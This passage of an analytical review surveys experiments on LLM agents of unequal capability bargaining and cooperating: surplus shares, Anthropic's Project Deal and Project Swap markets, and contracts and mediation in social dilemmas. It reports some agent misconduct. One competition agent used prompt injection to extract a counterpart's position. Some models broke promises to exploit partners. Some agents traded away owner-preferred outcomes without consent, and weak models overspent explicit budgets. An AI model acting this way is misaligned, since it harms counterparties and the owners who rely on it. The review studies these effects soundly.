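Qwen3-Max did poorly as a seller, keeping only 27 percent of the surplus on average (34 percent against GPT-5.2 and 21 percent against Gemini 3 Pro). As a buyer, it got around 60 percent against either model. When it bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91 percent. As a seller, it mostly set its offers by adding a margin to its costs, and it settled in fewer than two and a half rounds on average, while the other two models held out for more than four rounds when they sold to it. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82 to 92 percent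 of the surplus for itself.

The paper concludes that a provider's bargaining style is a better predictor than capability of who captures the surplus, and that style can override capability. The design doesn't support the second claim, because no flagship faced a cheaper model from another company, so no weaker model had the chance to beat a stronger one through its provider's style.

Even the first claim depends on treating all flagships as equally capable. The three models consistently rank in the same order, with Gemini 3 Pro first, GPT-5.2 second and Qwen3-Max third. If a common rating such as LMArena's also ranked them that way, the same results would be evidence that more capable models gain more. Zhang and colleagues use such a rating, and this alone could explain much of the apparent conflict between the two papers. They also cover a far wider range of models, and a general trend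 across thirty models can hold despite large exceptions among a few top models of similar capability.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also reports that capability accounts for 8 percent of the variation in the buyer's share that the experiment's design explains. This figure comes from self-pairings, in which both sides are equally capable, so it reflects only whether buyers get a larger share in stronger pairs than in weaker ones. It is not evidence that capability matters little when a strong model bargains with a weak one.

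The other 92 percent comes almost entirely from patience. The prompt gave each side a discount factor for its profit, applied for every round of delay, and included the other side's factor. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar agreed one round later is worth 90 cents, and with a factor of 0.4 it is worth 40. In the negotiations between the two GPT-5 models, buyers got about 67 percent when the seller was impatient and about 26 percent when they were impatient themselves. This difference of roughly 40 points is more than twice the 17-point difference between GPT-5.2's share when it bought from GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Mini's share when it bought from GPT-5.2. An owner who lets an agent reveal that it is in a hurry may therefore lose more than one who chooses a cheaper model.

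Even so, the models exploited impatience less than they could have in theory. In equilibrium, a very impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets about 13 percent of the surplus, but buyers in self-pairings got 40 percent. When the seller was the impatient one, buyers got 71 percent, compared with 91 percent in equilibrium. All nine models settled closer to an even split than the equilibrium, which benefits the side in the weaker position.

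*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) is harder to reconcile with these findings because it reports that better models do not negotiate any better. One possible reason, suggested by the case of GPT-4.1 Mini, is that general benchmarks may miss large differences in bargaining skill. If so, ranking a few models by those benchmarks may show no trend, even though one appears across thirty models.

### Deals that lose money

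Weak models sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off than walking away, because they miscalculate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the prompts told both sides not to accept a contract that would lose them money. When models negotiated against themselves, the cheapest tier still accepted a losing contract in 19.2 percent of deals, the middle tier in 0.6 percent, and the flagships in none.

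A single error by GPT-4o Mini or a comparable buyer can give the seller more than the entire surplus. In one negotiation, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units, reasoning that this left a small profit margin. It could expect only $2,161 in sales, so it lost $239 and the seller made a $1,200 profit. In another, a seller sold 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered its costs, which were $1,350.

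The tier average combines very different rates. GPT-4o Mini agreed to a loss-making contract in 36 percent of its deals and Qwen2.5-14B in 20 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the cheapest tier, did so in only 3 percent. This may be because Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only reasoning model of the three, but the other two are also the oldest models in the experiment, so their age could be the cause. Buyers made these mistakes more often than sellers, presumably because a seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer has to estimate uncertain sales.

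These figures come from models paired with themselves, so they don't show a strong model taking advantage of a weak one's arithmetic. When flagships from different providers met, only three of 1,440 deals lost money for one side, and Qwen3-Max was the seller in all three. A strong model would probably profit more from a partner like GPT-4o Mini, since it would only have to accept that partner's offers. Software that checks each contract for a loss before the agent accepts it would prevent such losses with any partner.

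### Knowing what the partner wants

Current models are good at working out what a negotiating partner cares about but bad at demanding concessions in return for it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, color, warranty and delivery date. In some games, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The table gives average payoffs over 100 games per row, on a scale where 0 is a player's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract.

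| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Knowing the buyer's priorities made the seller worse off. The seller's written reasoning shows that it understood them, but it used the information mainly to accommodate the buyer. Prices differed by less than $1,000 between sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior and sellers who didn't. The buyer's apparent gain is less certain, because the averages seem to cover only completed deals and more negotiations failed when the seller was informed. If each failure counts as 0, the buyer's average is about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

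Cosentino and colleagues then required both sides to name something to concede and something to demand in return before every offer. This didn't make the agreements more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent. They repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-R1 but always put the same model on both sides, so they can't say whether a stronger model would use the knowledge better against a weaker one.

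The final price depended much more on the first price that either side named than on how much the two sides cared about price. Ríos and colleagues found the same pattern. The rank correlation between opening offers and final prices was 0.78 when two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 bargained and 0.91 when two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro did, where 1 means that the opening offers perfectly predict how the final prices rank. An ambitious opening may therefore help more than a good understanding of the partner, which would help explain why Gemini 3 Pro did so well and why extra reasoning does so little. But making the first offer is not enough by itself. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers bargaining with a copy of the same model got 54 percent of the surplus when they made the first offer and 53 percent when they didn't.

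If firmness matters this much, a simple program might outbargain a language model. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, using negotiations over items that the two sides valued differently. The negotiators included nine language-model agents, simple fixed strategies, and agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful moves. The researchers treated the choice of negotiator as a move in a larger game and asked which negotiators an owner would have no reason to replace, given the other side's choice.

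A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the least exploitable and gave the best balance between total payoff and fairness. A fixed rule has far less general capability than the models it exploited, but under Gilboa and Samet's theory a weak player can profit from its rigidity in this way. Smithline and colleagues also found that strategic advice in the prompt reduced the models' most blatant mistakes.

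## What happens to people represented by the weaker agent?

People whose agents run on a weaker model tend to pay more when they buy and get less when they sell. In the main field experiment, they lost a few dollars per item, and there is little sign that they noticed. A weak agent can still be worth having if the alternative is to accept the first price offered.

### A marketplace for unwanted belongings

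Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. In December 2025, the company ran a week-long market among 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each volunteer had a $100 budget, which the company adjusted for the agent's purchases and sales and paid out afterwards as a gift card. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language on Slack, and the volunteers could not intervene.

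Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Capability here means product tier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that bargaining styles differ between providers, but those differences cannot explain the results here because both models come from the same provider.

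Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants learned which one only after completing a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect.

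| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | Probability if no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The effects on deals and prices are statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the other two are not. Two extra deals is a large difference, since the average participant in the real market made only about 5.4, counting purchases and sales. The price effects are also large for goods with a median price of $12 and a mean of $20.05. Someone who made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases would lose about $14 by being represented by Haiku.

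In one case, an Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent got $35 for the same stone. The Opus agent opened at $60, and several buyers bid the price up. The Haiku agent opened at $40, and a buyer talked the price down. Opening offers also strongly predicted final prices in the bargaining experiments of Cosentino, Ríos and their colleagues.

Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at an average price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. Anthropic estimates that changing the buyer's model changes the price of the same item by $2.45, less than half of this $5.55 gap. Much of the gap may come from differences in the goods, since the two averages cover different items.

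Even the estimates for the same item have a weakness, because only items that sold have a price. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose their own trades. If part of the Opus agents' advantage came from finding eager buyers, the estimates overstate their skill at haggling, though their owners benefit either way.

The participants were also an unusual group, since they were volunteers who worked for an AI company and were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to make sure people thought of him as nice and "not a haggler". The gap could be wider in a market where the other side is a company trying to maximize its profit.

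### Why higher prices don't mean lower welfare

These price differences only change how the participants divide the surplus. Weaker agents make the participants worse off as a group only if they miss worthwhile trades or make bad ones, which the price differences do not measure.

Haiku users' smaller number of deals doesn't settle this, because an Opus agent may have bought things that a Haiku agent would otherwise have bought. The four markets completed 782 deals, so the three besides the real one averaged about 199. Unless the second all-Opus market completed more than 224, the mixed markets averaged at least as many deals as the real one, where nobody had a weak agent.

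Counting deals is also a poor way to measure welfare. In the real market, an Opus agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. To measure the total gain, Anthropic would need to know how much each item was worth to its seller and its buyer.

The estimates suggest that prices would hardly change if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus. Sellers would get $2.68 more because of their own upgrade and $2.45 less because of the buyers', for a net rise of 23 cents. This assumes that the two effects add up, which Anthropic could not check because it ran no market with only Haiku agents. If they do, a better agent gives its user a price advantage only while the other side has a worse one.

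### Did the participants notice?

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four and asked them to rank the bundles of goods they had bought and sold. Of the 28 respondents who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. Participants also scored individual deals for fairness from 1 to 7, with each end of the scale marking a deal as unfair to a different side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06.

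Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realize they are losing out, but rankings from 28 users are too few to establish this. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant. If 61 percent of all such users preferred Opus, the same share as in this sample, a survey of this size would detect the preference only about one time in six.

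The fairness scores may also hide a difference. If the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, an Opus user's good purchases would lower the average and good sales would raise it, so the two could cancel out and leave a score near 4.

But the participants could compare four outcomes, which ordinary customers can't do. In this experiment, one agent sold a broken folding bike for $38 and another sold it for $65. A customer who received $38 would probably never learn that another agent could have sold the bike for more.

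### Houses, cars and electronics

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar disadvantage in simulated purchases, but it fell mainly on sellers. They collected 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and real estate, and had nine models negotiate over a sample of 50. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget.

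To measure how much people lose when a weaker agent represents them, the study used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model because it had bargained better than GPT-3.5 and two Qwen2.5 models. All four models are now old. The table covers 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Change in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
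| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Every change in price transfers payoff between the buyer and the seller. Buyers with a weaker agent lost 1 to 2 percent, while sellers with one lost 7 to 14 percent. In Project Deal, by contrast, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount, 12 or 13 percent of the mean price.

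Sellers probably lost more here because the negotiation started from the retail price, which both sides knew, and the buyer tried to bring it down. A weak seller could give away most of its margin, while a weak buyer usually only missed a discount. Even two copies of DeepSeek-R1 settled only 6 percent below retail.

The sellers' percentages also understate their losses because they measure revenue, not profit. Suppose an item costs the seller 80 percent of its retail price. The seller's profit is 13.9 percent of the retail price after a 6.1 percent discount, but only 2.6 percent after a 17.4 percent discount. Compared with the smaller discount, the larger one reduces revenue by about an eighth and profit by about four fifths.

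*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) also found that the outcome depends more on the agent under pressure to concede than on the one applying the pressure. In 1,049 games among fifteen agents, one agent held some money and another asked for it. Which agent held the money explained about half the variation in the amount transferred, while which agent asked explained about 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. The prompt told holders to keep the money, so some of the holder's effect may reflect how strictly each model follows instructions, which may matter as much to an owner as bargaining skill.

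Some weak models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment exceeded explicit budgets when acting as buyers. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The models overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, so this would mostly hurt people with little money. Cheap models do not necessarily overspend, since GPT-4o Mini, which is also cheap, had the lowest rate at 0.4 percent.

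Generous budgets caused a different problem, as several buyers revealed how much they could spend and then accepted a price above retail. Average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budget levels with the largest and smallest discounts. Part of this difference is automatic, since a buyer that stays within a small budget can close a deal only at a discount. But owners could avoid some overpayment by lowering their agents' spending limits, without changing the model.

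### Do the instructions matter as much as the model?

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Accounting for this shrank the difference to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which is also well within the range of chance.

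Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that prompts can matter a great deal. In their competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer. Every agent ran on GPT-4o Mini, so any consistent difference between them came from their prompts.

The researchers had another model score each prompt for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and self-interest. Warm agents reached more deals but got less from each one. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading a concession on one term for a concession on another, the extra deals more than made up for this. Dominant agents got more from the deals they reached, but the two sides created less value together. *Personality engineering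 with AI agents* (2026) summarizes a later version with more than 180,000 negotiations, in which warmth was associated with better results on every main measure and dominance was especially useful for claiming value.

The most successful prompts were much more elaborate than a request to be tough. The prompt that claimed the most value had its agent insert hidden commands into its messages, a technique called prompt injection, to make the other agent reveal its bargaining position. The agent then used that information to press for concessions. Its counterparts rated the experience among the worst in the competition. The best all-round prompt made its agent analyze its goals, price limits and counterpart before negotiating, and protected this analysis from the other side. That agent reached a deal 81 percent of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

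These findings are compatible with Anthropic's. Vaccaro and colleagues never varied the model, so they can't say whether a better model would have helped more than a better prompt. Their competitors wrote whole strategies and tested them in practice negotiations, while Anthropic's employees mostly mentioned a preferred style in a short interview. A typical request for toughness may have little effect even if the best of 253 prompts has a large one. A tough agent that is less warm as well as more dominant may also get better terms but fewer deals.

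Anthropic's test was also much less precise. The figures for aggressive buyers imply a margin of error of about $3.90 either way, so an aggressive style could have saved them as much as $3.30 an item, more than the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but participants chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly participants may have differed in other ways. The experiment therefore only weakly supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the prompt.

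A newer experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), supports this claim better. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade for one they would like. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

Agents ordered to be ruthless still did slightly better, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). Some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This may be good for the group, but the owner ends up with a less preferred book and may not have agreed to that. According to the same report, Anthropic has been asking law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair outcome.

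What owners tell their agents about their tastes may matter more than the style they ask for. In Project Swap, each participant ranked ten books, giving 45 pairs to compare. After a five-minute chat, the agents ordered 61 percent of the pairs as their owners had, or about 27 of 45, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly.

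### Do the gaps compound?

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) argues that unequal agents could widen existing social divides. People and firms may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Better models usually cost more to use, so those who are already rich can buy better representation. They can also run many agents at once, for instance to try several approaches to a task.

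Sharp and colleagues suggest that an initial advantage could grow in several ways. A firm with better agents may offer a better service and attract more customers, whose data it can use to improve its agents further. Connections and opportunities gained through good agents can lead to further ones, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect. People with few other resources may come to depend more on their agents, so they suffer more when those agents perform poorly.

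Project Deal is evidence of a gap but not of compounding, since it lasted a week and everyone started with the same budget. A consumer's losses compound only if they make it harder to get a better agent next time. If upgrading costs less than the $14 or so that a Haiku user would lose, the user can simply upgrade. But people who don't notice the loss have no reason to upgrade, so whether they notice matters at least as much to the argument as the size of the loss.

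The feedback between customers, data and better agents is a more plausible cause of lasting inequality, but it concerns competition between firms more than individual bargains. Sharp and colleagues present these effects as possibilities and call for measuring, for example, how many people use agents at each income level and how far free agents lag behind paid ones.

They also describe how agents could reduce inequality. If prices keep falling, a cheap agent may become good enough for most purposes, even if the best ones remain better. They discuss a proposal called universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to an agent of adequate quality. Some people could still have better agents, or more of them, much as some can now afford better lawyers.

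### A weak agent or no agent

The case for cheap agents is that most people now have nobody to negotiate for them. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy. An agent could compare prices, challenge an unfair charge or cancel a subscription, tasks that many people never get round to.

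Zhu and colleagues' results can support both this view and the pessimistic one. GPT-3.5 got a discount of only 3.0 percent from DeepSeek-R1, about half of what a stronger buyer got, but a shopper who would otherwise have paid the retail price still saves 3 percent.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online business, allows a similar comparison for eighteen newer models. It scores how much of the bargaining range a model keeps when it buys from suppliers, and accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50. Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, at 0.596, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.811. Even Kimi K2.6 therefore improved on the first quote by nearly a third as much as Claude Opus 4.7 did. But each supplier followed one of six preset behavior patterns, so the result may not hold when a strong model tries to exploit a weak one.

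A weak agent is worse than none if it makes deals its owner would have refused. Qwen2.5-7B's tendency to exceed its budget could easily cost its owner more than its small discounts save. A simple software check would prevent the worst of these losses, as it would with loss-making contracts.

Cheap agents also can't help people if companies refuse to deal with agents. Pattison and colleagues describe how online platforms block agents through technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits, often treating a customer's agent like a malicious bot. Amazon, for example, has won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity over agent access. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be allowed to do so through an authorized agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. Without such a rule, a shop could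 sell through a strong agent while barring its customers from using agents at all.

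## What keeps cooperation going among unequal models?

Enforceable agreements sustain cooperation among unequal models better than repeated interaction or reputation. When one experiment added enforcement to games between a strong and a weak model, the strong model gained more, because the weak one broke nearly all its promises without enforcement. Enforcement makes both sides carry out a deal but doesn't make the deal fair, so a weak negotiator can still end up with poor terms.

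### Four ways to make defection costly

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts, four mechanisms that change the rules of the game without changing the players' goals.

In a repeated game, defecting can lose a model points in later rounds. If a game at the conventional payoffs has an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round, a defector that faces permanent retaliation gains 2 points at once, then loses 2 points per round for an average of four more rounds. Defecting therefore yields more than cooperating in a round worth more than four times as much as the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents deal with each other, calls this danger "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many small dealings and then defects in the big one.

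Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see each new partner's record. Only strangers can then punish a defector, and they must interpret the record correctly. A player who defected to punish a defector looks like an exploiter unless the record also shows what its earlier partners had done.

Mediation lets a player hand its move to a neutral program whose plan everyone knows. A good plan cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Two delegators earn 3 points each. A player who does not delegate when its partner does faces a defector and earns at most 1. Nobody can exploit a delegator under this plan, which should help a model that judges its partners badly.

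Contracts change the payoffs themselves. Suppose both players agree that whoever defects pays the other a penalty of *p* points:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | *p*, 5 − *p* |
| A defects | 5 − *p*, *p* | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − *p* by defecting, so cooperating is better when the penalty *p* exceeds 2. If B defects, A gets *p* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, since two defectors' penalties cancel out, so cooperating is better when *p* exceeds 1. With any penalty above 2, A should therefore cooperate whatever B does, and neither player has to predict the other. A penalty of 1.5 is too small, because a player that keeps defecting would earn 3.5 points against a partner that gives in and cooperates, compared with 3 if both cooperated.

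Unenforced announcements don't change any of these payoffs, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could promise Llama that they would order the cheap meal and then order the expensive one.

### How well did the mechanisms work?

In theory, repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts can each support full cooperation between selfish players, though universal defection also remains an equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues tested these four mechanisms on the six models and four dilemmas in which nearly all the models had defected in one-shot play. In the repetition and reputation games, models saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. For mediation and contracts, each model drafted a proposal, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

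The table shows each model's average payoff on a scale from 0 percent (the payoff under universal defection) to 100 percent (the payoff under full cooperation). A model can exceed 100 percent by free-riding or by collecting payments from others.

| Mechanism | All six | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
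| None | 7 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 13 | 9 | −13 |
| Repetition | 59 | 62 | 59 | 63 | 65 | 54 | 50 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32 | 38 | 33 | 28 | 20 | 40 | 34 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23 | 27 | 28 | 15 | 9 | 32 | 26 |
| Mediation | 70 | 86 | 76 | 87 | 85 | 58 | 24 |
| Contracts | 80 | 56 | 83 | 106 | 114 | 78 | 45 |

Changing partners every round roughly halved the benefit of repetition. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with a partner that had no record, and longer records lowered cooperation further. In 58 percent of their decisions under reputation, the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were uncertain what the other players intended. Tewolde suspects that contracts and mediators are easier to understand than reputation. He also points out that the models had no agreed standard for judging a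 record, so a better-designed reputation system might work well.

Repeated play with the same partners brought the models 77 percent of the way to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33 percent in the three-player public goods game, where a player can't punish a free-rider without also hurting the third player. Contracts brought them 88 percent of the way in the public goods game, probably because a contract can penalize only the free-rider.

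The mechanisms with the highest totals also had the widest gaps between models. The best and worst models were 15 points apart under repetition, 63 under mediation and 69 under contracts. GPT-4o, the oldest model, and Qwen3-30B, the cheapest, often failed to delegate to the mediator that the vote had chosen, but both earned more under every mechanism than with no mechanism. Weak models didn't need to draft good contracts themselves, because one competent drafter was usually enough. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time.

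Contracts may even have shifted points from the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 point if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates fully. Without contracts, both models averaged 1.04. With contracts, Claude fell to 0.85 and Qwen rose to 1.78. Tewolde and colleagues remark that Claude was sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. But Claude's 0.85 has a margin of error of 0.62, so a few extreme bargains could account for the loss. Each average also covers games with all of a model's partners, so it doesn't show how much of Qwen's gain came from Claude.

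### Promises between a strong and a weak model

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos et al., 2026) reports results for individual pairings. Two players cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green. Entering a square uses up a chip of its color. A player who reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. On the boards for the mixed pairings, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. If both take the shortest route, they score 70 each.

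In this version, players promise to use one of their own chips for a later move by their partner instead of swapping chips, and they can refuse when that move comes. Keeping a promise uses up a chip worth 5 points, so a selfish player has a reason to keep its promise only while it still needs something from its partner. The models' prompt included instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit.

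Wyse and colleagues classify GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as strong and Qwen3-30B as weak, although Haiku is the cheapest tier in its range. Each row covers 20 boards.

| Moves first | Moves second | First player's score | Second player's score | Promises kept by first | Promises kept by second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 | 60.5 | 78% | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 63.0 | 70.5 | 100% | 70% |
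| GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-30B | 0.0 | 8.0 | 27% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 51.5 | 3.2 | 6% | 79% |

How much Qwen gained depended on which model moved first. When Qwen moved first, it used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating, which left GPT-4.1 unable to reach the goal. When Qwen moved second, it rejected GPT-4.1's offers, so GPT-4.1 never got the chips it needed and Qwen usually failed as well.

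Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 against Qwen, down from 60.9 against its own copy, while Qwen scored 29.8, up from 5.8. This is a payoff transfer from the stronger model to the weaker one, although most of what GPT-4.1 lost did not go to Qwen. Qwen showed little strategy in this, since it also broke 94 percent of its promises across the games with its own copy, and the copies seldom reached the goal when they needed each other. Like Llama-3-8B in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it ruined cooperation with any partner.

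When GPT-4.1 played Haiku, it broke between a fifth and a third of its promises, while Haiku kept all 81 of its own. Compared with playing against copies of themselves, GPT-4.1 gained about 9 points and Haiku lost about 8. A model that always keeps its word can therefore lose points to a partner of similar strength.

### What enforcement added

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. The most effective kind lists which squares each player will pay for, and a program transfers the chips automatically. A second kind is written in ordinary language, and a judge model decides whether the contract covers each move. A third does not enforce promises, but players can offer each other points for reaching the goal. The table shows GPT-4.1's and Qwen's scores, averaged over both orders.

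| Agreement | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-30B | Combined, out of 140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | 1.6 | 29.8 | 31 |
| Points for reaching the goal | 2.0 | 19.3 | 21 |
| Ordinary language, with a judge | 24.3 | 36.6 | 61 |
| Automatic transfers | 51.3 | 56.2 | 107 |

Offering points for reaching the goal didn't help GPT-4.1, because Qwen could still refuse to pay and usually did. Ordinary-language contracts were weaker than automatic transfers, but the judge wasn't the reason, since it made only 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves. When copies of the same model played under these contracts, they often cited the agreement as a reason to refuse further trades, even though it didn't cover every chip they needed.

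Automatic transfers made both models much better off than promises alone. But GPT-4.1 scored 12 points less than it did with its own copy under the same kind of contract, while Qwen scored 6 points more than it did with its own. The stronger model therefore subsidized the weaker one, and the pair still reached 77 percent of the best possible total.

Enforcement was less useful when the partner kept its promises anyway. Between GPT-4.1 and Haiku, automatic transfers closed the payoff gap, but the combined score fell from about 132 to 120. A contract can lock players into a poor plan, and these models often misjudged which squares they needed.

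Contracts also don't remove differences in bargaining power, and a program enforces an unfair contract as reliably as a fair one. On some boards, only one player can finish alone. When two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated point payments on such boards, the independent player secured a net 12.9 points if each could see the other's position and 5.1 if neither could. In one negotiation, the dependent player agreed to hand over 18 of its 20 points for finishing and got nothing in return.

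### What happens in whole populations?

Owners can abandon models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with a population that began with equal shares of six models, repeatedly increasing the shares of models with above-average payoffs. Without a mechanism for supporting cooperation, payoffs fell from 7 percent of the way to the full-cooperation level to 2 percent, as GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated, disappeared from the population. With repetition, mediation or contracts, payoffs rose to at least 99 percent.

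Exploiters did badly once their victims became scarce. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start of one simulation and the second-lowest at the end. But some of the cooperation arose because selection removed the weaker models, so the result doesn't show that strong and weak models would keep cooperating in a market where some people can't afford to switch models.

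A different kind of simulation tests whether aggressive or cooperative strategies spread. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each population has twelve players, and a single model writes all their strategies. At every step, the simulation copies one player, favoring high scorers, and replaces a random player with the copy. This continues until only one attitude remains.

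When aggressive, cooperative and neutral players started in equal numbers, aggression was never the most common winner. It usually failed even when eight of the twelve players started as aggressive. The scores of the strategies that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from the basic prompt show why. Aggressive players averaged 1.0 point a round against each other and about 1.9 against the rest, while cooperative and neutral players earned nearly 3 among themselves. With eight aggressive players at the start, an aggressive player would therefore average 1.3 points a round and a cooperative one 2.2. Aggression took over in 12 percent of those runs, compared with the 67 percent expected if scores made no difference.

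Mistakes removed most of that protection. When a tenth of all moves flipped at random, aggression took over in 60 percent of the same runs. The figure ranged from 52 to 77 percent across all the models and prompts.

These populations mix different attitudes but not different levels of capability. A mixture of strong and weak models would differ in at least two ways. Weak models would probably make more mistakes than strong ones, as the lower-scoring people did in Proto and colleagues' experiment, whereas here everyone errs equally often. A strong model's aggressive strategies would also meet a weak model's cooperative ones. There is some reason to worry about this, because when the models criticized and rewrote their own strategies, the aggressive ones improved relative to the cooperative ones in all four cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the aggressive strategies' payoff rose from 61 to 91 percent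 of what the cooperative strategies earned. Better-written aggressive strategies are evidently less self-defeating, and a more capable model might write even better ones.

### Matching agents by capability

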